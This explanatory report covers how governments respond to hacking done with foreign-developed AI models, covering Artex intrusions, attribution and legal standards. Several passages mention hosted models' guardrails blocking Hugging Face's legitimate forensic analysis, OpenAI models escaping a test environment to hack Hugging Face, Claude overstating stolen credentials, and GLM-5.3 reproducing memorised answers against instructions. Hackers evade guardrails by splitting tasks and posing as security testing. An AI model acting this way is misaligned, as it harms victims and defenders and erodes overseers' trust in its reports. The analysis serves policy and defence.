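# Government responses to hacking with foreign-developed AI models: enforcement options against states, contractors and criminals

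## Who can be reached when a foreign AI model is used for hacking

Hackers now use AI models for much of the work of breaking into computer networks, and the models often come from companies outside the victim's country. Governments respond mostly with existing tools: criminal charges, seizure of servers and money, requests to other countries for evidence, sanctions, claims under international law and, sometimes, operations against the hackers' own systems. More recently, they have also tried to limit who can obtain AI models and the computing power to run them. When hackers use an AI model, the investigation also involves new people and companies, such as the developer who trained the model, the author of the software that steers it and, in some cases, a provider that runs it for paying customers. Whether a government can reach any of them depends on where they are and how the hacker obtained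 the model.

A foreign-developed model is an AI model whose developer is outside the jurisdiction of the government that wants to act. An American model is therefore foreign to the European Union but not to the United States.

### Models, guardrails and agent frameworks

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and this difference causes much of the enforcement problem.

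Developers usually add guardrails, which are training and filters intended to make a model refuse harmful requests, but their quality varies widely. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so the comparison calls for some caution.

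A language model by itself only returns text. To attack a network, it needs an agent framework (which researchers also call scaffolding), software that lets a model plan steps, run commands and act on the results with little human input. The framework and the model can come from different places. A Chinese engineer released one such framework, Artex, in the summer of 2026, and hackers then used it for attacks. Artex has no model of its own, according to Constantin (2026) in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. Users connect whichever model is available and can switch to another later without changing the rest.

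### Logs and a switch

A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can log each customer's requests and close the account. These logs can be extensive. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) identifies 13,873 separate hostile actions from what Anthropic observed on 832 accounts. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and they are a subset of all the bans. The company also blocks some prohibited requests as they arrive and shares technical indicators with governments.

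The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and cannot monitor or shut off copies that people run on their own hardware. Users can also retrain the model to remove its guardrails, or delete the filtering code. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Download sites can remove them, which deters many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

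Whether a provider has records of the hacking depends on how the operator reaches the model. Many open-weight models can also be rented on a company's servers, and that company then has logs like any other provider. Criminal sellers sometimes misrepresent which model they use. Google described an underground service called Xanthorox that advertised itself as an independent model but relied on commercial hosted models whose guardrails Xanthorox's makers had bypassed. Investigators who believed the advertisement would overlook a provider with records.

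### An attack across five countries

In a hypothetical case, the operator, meaning the person or group that directs an intrusion, lives in country A. The operator downloads model weights that a company in country B has published, connects them to an agent framework whose author lives in country C, rents a server from a hosting company in country D, and breaks into a hospital's network in country E.

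E's government can ask any of these parties for help, directly or through the authorities of the country concerned. It can give orders only to those under its own jurisdiction, which in many legal systems includes a foreign company with an office in E. It can seize only what it or a willing partner can reach.

E's investigators start at the hospital, where they need no other government's help. They can ask the hospital for copies of its disks and network records, and a court can order it to preserve them. The records show traffic from the rented server. A court can then order internet providers in E to block the server's address, which helps until the operator rents another server.

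The hosting company in D is the most promising foreign party. It probably has a customer name (perhaps a false one), a payment record, the addresses from which the customer logged in, and the machine itself. If the company has no presence in E, the investigators ask D's authorities through mutual legal assistance, the procedure for gathering evidence for another state's criminal case. D's police can copy the disk and take the server offline. An agent framework can leave its instructions and settings on the machine where it runs, so the disk may make up for some of the logs that the open-weight model never produced. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI learned which models Artex users preferred by analysing installations that attackers controlled. If the operator rented graphics processors to run the weights, the company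 that supplied them also has a billing record.

If these traces identify an operator in A, E's police have no authority to act there, but E's prosecutors can charge the operator and ask A to arrest and extradite them. If A's government refuses, E can issue a warrant and wait for the operator to travel, seize any of the operator's money that passes through E or a friendly country, or impose a designation, which places a named person or company on a sanctions list.

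The framework's author in C has probably never heard of the operator. E can ask the author and the site that distributes the code to withdraw it, and a court may be able to order the site to do so if it does business in E, but there is little to seize. Artex's developer removed the public code in October 2026 and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. Whether publishing such software is itself a crime depends on national law and on what the author knew and intended.

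The remaining party is the developer in B. Its model may have made the attack possible, but it can help the investigation least because it has no record of the operator's requests. It also cannot disable the operator's copy. E can ask the developer, or B's government, for stronger guardrails on the next release. If the developer sells services in E, E's government can regulate or ban them. These measures affect only future models or lawful customers, so the operator can keep using the copy already downloaded.

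### The same attack through a hosted model

Now change one fact. The company in B keeps its weights private, and the operator pays for access over the internet.

B's company now has an account with an email address, payment details and login addresses, and it may have a transcript of what the operator told the model to do to the hospital. E's police can ask the company to preserve those records and close the account, and the company can agree the same day, without a treaty. To get the contents, the police will usually need a legal request through B's authorities, or an order from a court in E if the company has a branch there.

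Speed is a large part of the benefit of reaching the provider. The FBI alert that Greig covered described intrusions that went from first targeting to administrator-level control in under three hours. Mutual legal assistance is too slow for that, but a provider that monitors its own servers can sometimes respond in time.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had got into a handful of them. The hackers had got past the model's guardrails by splitting the work into small tasks and passing it off as defensive security. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Anthropic could discover the group and cut it off only because the hackers had chosen a model whose provider could see what they were doing. Even then, it stopped them only after some intrusions had succeeded.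 Any European organisation among the targets was attacked with a foreign-developed model and depended on an American company to act voluntarily.

If that company and its government had both been unwilling to help, the logs would still have existed, but E could not have read them. E's police are little better off with a model hosted in an unfriendly country than with one whose weights are open. Even when the provider helps, the operator can connect the framework to another model or use someone else's account, which police would trace to another victim. Greig reports that Amazon's security staff found groups stealing access credentials for AI models and using the stolen access to look for more.

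### The kinds of actor

The operator in A could be one of several kinds of people. An officer of a state agency, such as an intelligence service or a military unit, acts on government orders, and the home government will not normally surrender the officer. A state-linked contractor is a private company or group that hacks for a government client. A summary on Mondaq ties the espionage group Salt Typhoon to three Chinese technology firms that supply China's intelligence services. Contractors have company registrations, bank accounts and other customers, which an intelligence officer may lack. Just Security describes China's state-affiliated groups as, in effect, businesses that hack widely and sell what they steal to government and commercial buyers.

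Whether a criminal who hacks for profit can be reached depends more on whether their home government cooperates than on which tools they use. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Finnish authorities detained a 19-year-old alleged member of Scattered Spider, a group known for extorting large companies, in April 2026, and that Finland had extradited him to the United States by late June. In a country that refuses to cooperate, he might have faced only a public indictment. Criminals, contractors and states also overlap, since a contractor may steal for itself outside its government work and a government may tolerate criminals whose work it finds useful.

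Other parties supply something used in the attack without directing it. A tool author writes the framework, a model developer trains the model, and a hosting company rents out the server. Any of them may be innocent, careless or a knowing accomplice, even when their conduct is the same. For example, a hosting company that has never received a complaint is a witness, but it may become a suspect if it keeps a customer online after repeated warnings.

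A model's country of origin does not by itself show who used it. In July 2026, models from the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their guardrails interfered because the evidence contained real attack commands. Uren reports that it instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hackers also have ordinary commercial reasons for choosing a model. The FBI attributed the popularity of DeepSeek's Chinese models among Artex users to their capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails.

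### Punishing, disrupting and denying means

Enforcement can aim to punish these actors, disrupt their operations or deny them the means for future attacks. Punishing a person or company requires knowing who they are, evidence that can withstand challenge and, for a prison sentence, custody. Disruption interrupts an operation or a group's ability to carry on, for instance by seizing the server in D or closing the account in B. The police can do that without knowing who the operator is. Denial keeps models, frameworks, computing power or money out of hackers' hands. It can begin before any crime has happened, but it tends to burden lawful users of the same things.

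The FBI's cyber strategy prioritizes arrests, prosecutions and extraditions "wherever they are achievable". The FBI acknowledges that hackers in permissive jurisdictions are often beyond its immediate reach, so it also counts disrupting infrastructure, seizing funds and dismantling tools as success. Evidence gathered for a trial can also support sanctions or an arrest by a partner.

The strategy's case for dismantling tools is that hackers must then rebuild their methods. That holds for a private piece of malware or a criminal service with a few servers, but much less for published weights or a framework with hundreds of copies, where the operator has nothing to rebuild. Cutting off access works better against hosted models, though the effect is limited. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight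 model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, an operator shut out of every closed model loses about half a year of progress, and the hospital in E is no safer from anything the older models could already do.

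## Recorded intrusions that used foreign-developed models

Much of the public evidence about these intrusions comes from operators' mistakes. Several times in 2026, security researchers found servers or archives that hackers had left open on the internet, containing the settings and session records of their AI agents. In other cases, a cloud company saw the attack in its own logs. Model developers have only occasionally reported a customer. The record therefore overrepresents careless operators, and it often does not show which model carried out the intrusion or how much a person helped.

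### Artex

The largest group of recent cases involved Artex, the agent framework from China. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates Artex's release on the code-sharing site GitHub to July 2026, while Greig gives August and names the developer as Li Puhua. Artex is a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weak points, but it works the same way without permission.

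The developer withdrew the code on 8 October. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer called Artex a tool for learning, research and authorised testing, and promised to release no more public versions. In early November, with copies still circulating, the security company Censys counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible from the open internet. The FBI thinks the real number is much higher because the count misses panels behind firewalls. Some of the 1,600 may belong to people testing their own networks.

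Artex works with both American models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and Chinese ones, but the FBI found Chinese models most often in the attackers' copies. DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. The FBI's alert gives no figures for this. Its list of "open-source or Chinese-origin" models also includes Grok, which an American company makes, so not every model in that category is foreign-developed.

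The FBI's recent notices can also mislead because they use "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The FBI means ordinary language models, since its alert uses "SI model" and "LLM" (large language model) interchangeably.

### South Korean banks

Attacks on South Korean financial firms began on 1 October 2026. By 5 October, they had hit seven firms, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, as Park reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026).

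The American security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Publicly accessible directories on the servers held settings for Artex and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program for software developers. According to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), Artex ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the attacker used Grok 4.6 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 for additional Claude Code sessions.

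Headlines about "Claude agents" are hard to interpret because Claude Code is an agent program that users can connect to another company's model. At least some of the sessions ran on Chinese or rival American models, and the quoted passages do not establish whether Claude was also used. An investigator who requested records only from Anthropic might find very little.

CrowdStrike also thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that buys access to models and sells it on. If so, the reseller may have records of the attacker's payments even if DeepSeek knows only the reseller.

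The attacker's identity is uncertain. CrowdStrike found personal details that may belong to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but it could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). South Korean police were still examining whether the attacker was one person or an organised group when Lee (2026) wrote *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the incidents.

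The attacker's motive is unclear. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny relays a report that the attacker's own records contained no specific plan for making money. The FBI describes Artex as needing minimal human input once someone has set a goal, but that describes the tool's design. Finding out how often this attacker stepped in would require the session histories.

### ConnectWise

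The best-documented use of Artex by a group with suspected state links is the attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American supplier of IT management software. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies data from customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, so it has standing permission to access them. Anyone who steals the service's credentials gains the same access.

In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft traced the ConnectWise attack to a group that it calls Storm-0940 and regards as aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) describes the sequence of events. Over four days ending on 14 October, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, failing more than 151,000 times without getting in. The next day it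 turned to ConnectWise and used AI agents to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments. In some of them, the agents also explored the user directory and changed credentials so that the group could return. ConnectWise shut down services that Saturday and began restoring them four days later.

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used Artex to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud). In its November alert, the FBI restated this as a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft never said how many customers the group had compromised, and it warned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone viewed or stole data. The figure is better evidence of how widely the agents tried to gain access than of how many organisations they harmed.

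The other figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, has become shorthand for AI speed. Kapko also gives it as the peak rate of failed log-ons during the password guessing. Ordinary scripts have long been able to guess passwords at high speed, so what the agents did after they got in seems more informative. Microsoft said most of the targeting failed but the group still gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

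AsiaOne reported in *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) that ConnectWise's chief executive agreed that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to be responsible. Kapko names the framework but no model, so the ConnectWise intrusion clearly involved foreign-developed software but only possibly a foreign-developed model. CrowdStrike did identify a model in a different set of intrusions, reporting in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that the hackers had combined Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

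### American government systems

According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the *New York Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that American officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into a system that analysts at the CIA and other spy agencies use to study publicly available information. Officials and outside experts also thought that China-linked hackers had probably used Artex to attack the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country consult. Officials suspected that Artex was also used in an attack on the Agriculture Department, which interrupted online systems for paying farmers.

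The extent of the damage is still unknown. When news of the CIA breach first broke in November, officials reportedly said they had resolved the disruption, and nobody had established what, if anything, the hackers took, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carried a Reuters story under a headline that called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but officials described the CIA system as unclassified. Reuters could not verify the *Times* report. The press accounts do not identify the model behind any of the three breaches.

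On 5 December the FBI published a further notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), confirming that hackers had used Artex and other agent frameworks in campaigns since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. Its description of the activity does not name the agencies or the attackers. The notice explains how defenders can recognise Artex, for example by the word "artex" in file names or in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website. Hackers can change these names and labels, so the presence or absence of the word does not prove whether an intrusion involved Artex.

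Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said that hackers who move this fast sacrifice stealth and depth, Constantin reports. The FBI likewise describes Artex's traffic as noisy. Investigators may therefore detect such intrusions sooner and collect more traces of them, though possibly too late to stop them.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

Hackers can do this kind of work without Artex. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on a four-day intrusion that the Israeli company Dream had reconstructed from an archive of 1,395 files it had found online. The hackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. They then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

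Dream itself did not name the target, saying only that it had alerted a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment. The stolen files were in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan, and the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China. Dream did not attribute the intrusion to a particular group.

The model is even harder to identify. TechRadar's article opens by saying that eight open-source AI models built the hacking program. Later in the article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck describes up to eight subagents working at once, in twelve waves. Subagents are workers that an agent framework runs in parallel, and all eight could use the same model. The two tools that TechRadar names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, not models. The intrusion may well have used a Chinese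 open-weight model, but the published details do not prove it.

The agents did much of what a human team would have done, ranking possible ways in, changing course when one failed and looking up alternatives online. People still chose the target, set up the system and described the work to the models as a routine security test so that the guardrails would not stop it. The weaknesses Hogue-Spears lists were familiar ones: exposed development systems, faulty log-in checks and passwords that staff could have built from employee numbers. The agents' search for previously unknown software flaws produced no confirmed way into the live systems. Better basic security would have blocked the routes that worked, whichever model the hackers had chosen.

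### A lone operator in Zhuhai

The model's work is easiest to separate from the human's in a smaller case. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a Chinese-speaking hacker who uses the name "knaithe" and lives in Zhuhai, China. The hacker sent instructions over the messaging service Telegram to Hermes Agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model. One instruction led the agent to start a file server in the hacker's main folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 found access keys, target lists and session logs there.

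In one logged session in May, the model worked from a single initial task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the operator. The model first looked for a flaw in one software product, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because of how the target was set up. It then compared ten families of products and chose another. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems that ran this product and probed roughly 40 of them. Three had vulnerable versions, but none had the unprotected form that the attack required. Unit 42 estimates that the system did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

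In the recovered logs, the model did not break into any system. All of the confirmed successes came from separate campaigns that the operator ran by hand with conventional scripts, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Headlines such as Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) could easily leave readers thinking that DeepSeek had carried out the successful attacks. Unit 42 argues that the model narrowly failed and would have broken into targets with weaker default settings, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

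Treating this as a case of a foreign-developed model is further complicated because the autonomous attacks targeted systems inside China, where DeepSeek is a domestic company. The foreign target that the operator pursued most persistently, a government body in Malaysia, was attacked in the manual campaign. Malaysia's police would have a suspect and a victim, but they could not conclude from this evidence that DeepSeek had caused the harm. China's police have a domestic reason to be interested in the operator.

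The operator also used DeepSeek through the company's own servers, so DeepSeek could have closed the account even though it is best known for open-weight models. The operator reached Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary to make the use harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar step by DeepSeek.

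### Thirteen servers in Hong Kong

In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong, rented from four hosting companies, that contained victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The hackers had used Claude Code together with DeepSeek-v4-pro, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), a brief that summarises another outlet's report. They used the models to look for ways around defences, rework existing attack code and produce fake log-in pages.

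This resembles how a programmer uses an AI assistant, with people still directing the intrusion. Even so, there were many victims. The hackers took employee data from a government system in Thailand and breached a system for citizens' complaints in Afghanistan. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecommunications firm in Taiwan, as well as financial companies on several continents. In the United States, they did only early scouting.

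As in the South Korean case, "Claude Code" refers to the program rather than the model, and the brief does not establish whether the program was running an American or a Chinese model. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has any transcripts that Thai police could request.

### Do hackers attack more often with AI?

These individual cases cannot show whether AI has increased the total amount of hacking, but TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has tried to measure the change. It found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software, as reported in Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers said DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and users can customise them.

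AI plausibly explains at least part of the increase. Artex lets a small group run several intrusions at once, and Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period. For example, a government might have ordered more espionage, or the groups might have hired more people. TeamT5 could check this by comparing them with similar groups that had not adopted AI, if it could find any.

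The count also depends on the definition of an attack. If every attempt to get into a network counts separately, an agent that tries three hundred ways in adds three hundred attacks, while a person who tries three adds three. Agents are noisy too, so a research firm may notice attacks that it would previously have missed. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, so even if AI caused the whole increase, the figure would not show how much of it came from Chinese models or how much a government could prevent by restricting them.

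### GTG-1002 and the American model

By comparison, the operators of the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic announced in November 2025 chose a hosted American model. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

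Anthropic estimated from its logs that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target campaign. It also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained log-in details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

No outsider has seen the attacks on the South Korean banks or on Taiwan in comparable detail. Researchers arrived after the damage and depended on whatever the hackers had left behind. Anthropic's account also has limits, because the company sells the model, chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. Outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure without the logs.

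GTG-1002 relied on Claude, whereas the operator in Zhuhai only tried out American tools and used DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks. Unit 42 thinks the American providers' controls probably pushed the operator towards the more permissive model. If so, OpenAI's controls worked as intended, but the operator continued the attempted attacks with DeepSeek.

### How capable the open-weight models are

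The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, as the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks. It put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months. These estimates depend on which tests and closed models are used for comparison, so they may not conflict.

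The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This standard is generous, since a model can fail most of its attempts at an attack and still get credit for it. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the scores allow only a rough comparison.

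The gap nearly disappears on the narrower skill of developing working attacks on software flaws. In tests that Anthropic reported in September, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 14%. A possible explanation is that open-weight models have almost caught up at writing individual attacks but still struggle to sustain a long operation. An operator can partly compensate by directing the operation personally or using a good agent framework.

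Irregular's tests had no real victims. In separate exercises, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular's researchers had told it not to, so it got correct answers without doing the work the exercises were supposed to measure. A benchmark that records only the final answer could therefore overstate what the model can do with an unfamiliar network.

Most of the recorded intrusions were easier than these simulations. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, and the agents in the Taiwanese case got in through poorly secured log-in systems. A model four or even seven months behind the best is good enough for attacks of that kind. Hackers also adopt new models quickly. The attacker in South Korea was using GLM-5.3 by early October, about two months after Zhipu published it.

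## Attribution: identifying the operator, the sponsor and the model

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and, separately, which state, if any, is responsible for it. When hackers use AI, investigators need to find out which machines were used in the attack, who directed them, whether a state backed those people, and which AI model the attackers used.

Investigators can have strong evidence about the operator, the sponsor or the model and almost none about the other two. In the South Korean bank attacks, CrowdStrike published its findings on the attacker's servers and main model within a week of the first attack, but it could not confirm its lead on a person. Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to a group with suspected state links, but the public still does not know which model the group used.

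Loose wording causes the most trouble when attributing an attack to a state. Security companies and officials use "China-linked", "China-nexus", "state-aligned" and "state-sponsored" almost interchangeably. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) applies both "China-linked" and "state-sponsored" to Storm-0940, the group that Microsoft regards as aligned with the Chinese state. A group may have links to China simply because its members live there, whereas sponsorship implies that a government paid for or ordered the work. The security company Deepwatch attributes the campaign run from servers in Hong Kong "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators", which leaves unclear whether the analysts are confident that a state was involved or only confident in their suspicion.

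### How much proof each response needs

A government needs far less proof to take a server offline than to imprison someone, and it has to establish different facts for each. The table gives the usual standards, using American law as the example where countries differ.

| Response | What the government must establish | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a server | The machine's role | Probable cause to believe that it holds evidence of a crime or helped to commit one |
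| Accusing a state in public | The sponsor | No legal minimum; intelligence agencies state their own confidence |
| Imposing sanctions | The person or company, and the conduct that the sanctions law covers | A factual basis that survives court review, well short of criminal proof |
| Filing criminal charges | The person | Probable cause |
| Winning a conviction | The person, and usually what they knew or intended | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
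| Taking countermeasures | The state's legal responsibility | No agreed standard, but a state that accuses the wrong country breaks the law itself |

The difference between the evidence needed for a charge and for a conviction is smaller in practice than in the table, because the US Justice Department tells its prosecutors to bring a case only if they expect to have enough admissible evidence to win it. For these responses, the government needs to know which model the operator used only if it wants to act against the model's developer.

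American intelligence analysts distinguish probability from confidence. In their published standards, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%. "High confidence" means that a judgement rests on strong evidence and reasoning, but the judgement can still be wrong.

An intelligence agency can also rely on an intercepted call or an informant inside a ministry. A prosecutor who wants to use the same evidence at trial generally has to show it to the defence. So a government may know who the operator is and still be unable to prosecute without exposing a source.

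### The ordinary evidence

Most attribution relies on a few kinds of evidence that predate AI agents. Rented servers, and the addresses from which someone logged in to them, can lead investigators to a customer, as can payments. Code sometimes shows its author's habits, such as an unusual way of hiding text or a repeated mistake. The operator's working hours and language suggest where that person lives. The choice of targets suggests a motive. For example, few criminals can make money from a foreign ministry's correspondence, although a contractor can sell it to a government.

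Human sources and leaked documents are often the best evidence about a sponsor. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* examines internal files from Knownsec, a Chinese security company that also sells tools for breaking into email accounts and browsers. It concludes from organisational charts, customer lists and briefings that Knownsec's main clients were police bureaus, defence research institutes and probably the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Investigators could not get a customer list by studying a victim's network. But the list shows only that a government body was a client, and investigators would still have to connect that client to a particular intrusion.

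Chinese hacking groups were difficult to tell apart long before they used AI agents. At the 2024 Black Hat security conference, Demboski described the first stage of the Crimson Palace espionage campaign, in which the initial attribution was "puzzling". The activity overlapped with that of at least four known groups, and analysts already assumed that Chinese groups shared tools and reused infrastructure. The analysts sorted the intrusions into clusters by comparing patterns of activity over time.

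### What agents erase and what they leave

AI agents weaken some of this evidence. If a model writes the code, many of the code's stylistic traits come from the model and also appear in the work of thousands of other users. If the operator runs a public framework, the commands look much like those of anyone else using it. An agent can also work through the night, so the timing of an attack may be a poor guide to when its operator is awake.

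Analysts have often treated a complex operation against many targets as a sign of a well-funded state group. The FBI warns that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, so this inference is now much less reliable.

Operators now write down what they want in prompts, which programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log on the computer where they run. Talos, the research arm of the American company Cisco, has collected many of these logs from hackers who failed to protect them.

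Prompts can reveal abilities that the finished code hides. In one set of five sessions, a man running a bulk-mail operation understood how email providers limit traffic but left nearly all the programming to the AI. Talos judged him to be an experienced mail operator and a fairly weak developer, which an analyst could not easily have learned from the AI-written software alone. However, older evidence tied the operation to an identity: the registration records of its web domain and complaints published about the same site more than a decade earlier.

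In another case, Talos had no transcript but did have the operator's standing instructions to the AI. The working notes were in French, and the instruction file recorded that the user spoke French through voice input. Talos concluded with medium confidence that the operator is a French speaker. That level of confidence seems about right, because a hacker could plant French notes to mislead investigators, but doing so consistently across private working files would take a lot of work. French speakers live in dozens of countries, so the finding narrows the search but isn't enough to determine which police force should take over.

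Exposed control panels are another new source of evidence. CrowdStrike's investigation of Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, began with attacks from a single Artex controller on 17 October. Over 11 days the attackers used the controller to target organisations in at least 14 countries. It also intermittently exposed their tools, target files and agent transcripts to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, which fits espionage better than ordinary crime. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

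### The Artex fingerprints and the rented server

The recent American breaches are a good test of how much these clues help with attribution. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists several signs of Artex besides the word "artex" in file names and program labels. These can include accounts created within seconds of each other and files numbered in sequence. Some other signs, such as rapid queries to several of a site's interfaces, also occur with other agent frameworks. Operators can replace the program's label with a reassuring one, such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

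The notice also lists 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI advises organisations to check the addresses against current data before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses. Police have the same problem, since the company that holds an address in December may have no connection to the hacker who used it in October.

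Even a perfect match with Artex identifies only the software. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft has found two Chinese state-backed groups using it, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, as well as hackers backed by North Korea and others seeking money. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) gives Microsoft's full tally as six groups: two backed by China, two backed by North Korea, and two criminal gangs, one of which operates from Cambodia.

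The number of possible users is growing too. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers have identified 8,427 exposed consoles, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. They counted by internet address, so a console that changed address could be counted twice. Still, an investigator who finds Artex on a victim's network in December learns less about the culprit than one who found it in August.

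The unnamed officials who blamed China-affiliated hackers cited the Artex tool, other forensic details from the intrusions and the choice of targets, according to YAC News. Early signs pointed to China in November, and the officials were more confident by December, Constantin reports. They were most confident about the CIA system and described the other two breaches only as likely.

The most specific public evidence came from SpyCloud, a Texas security company that studied a server the hackers appeared to be renting. Activity on the server matched the working day in China. This is more useful than the Artex label because it reflects people's behaviour. AI agents could have kept the server busy all night, so if activity followed office hours, someone was probably starting the tasks or checking the results.

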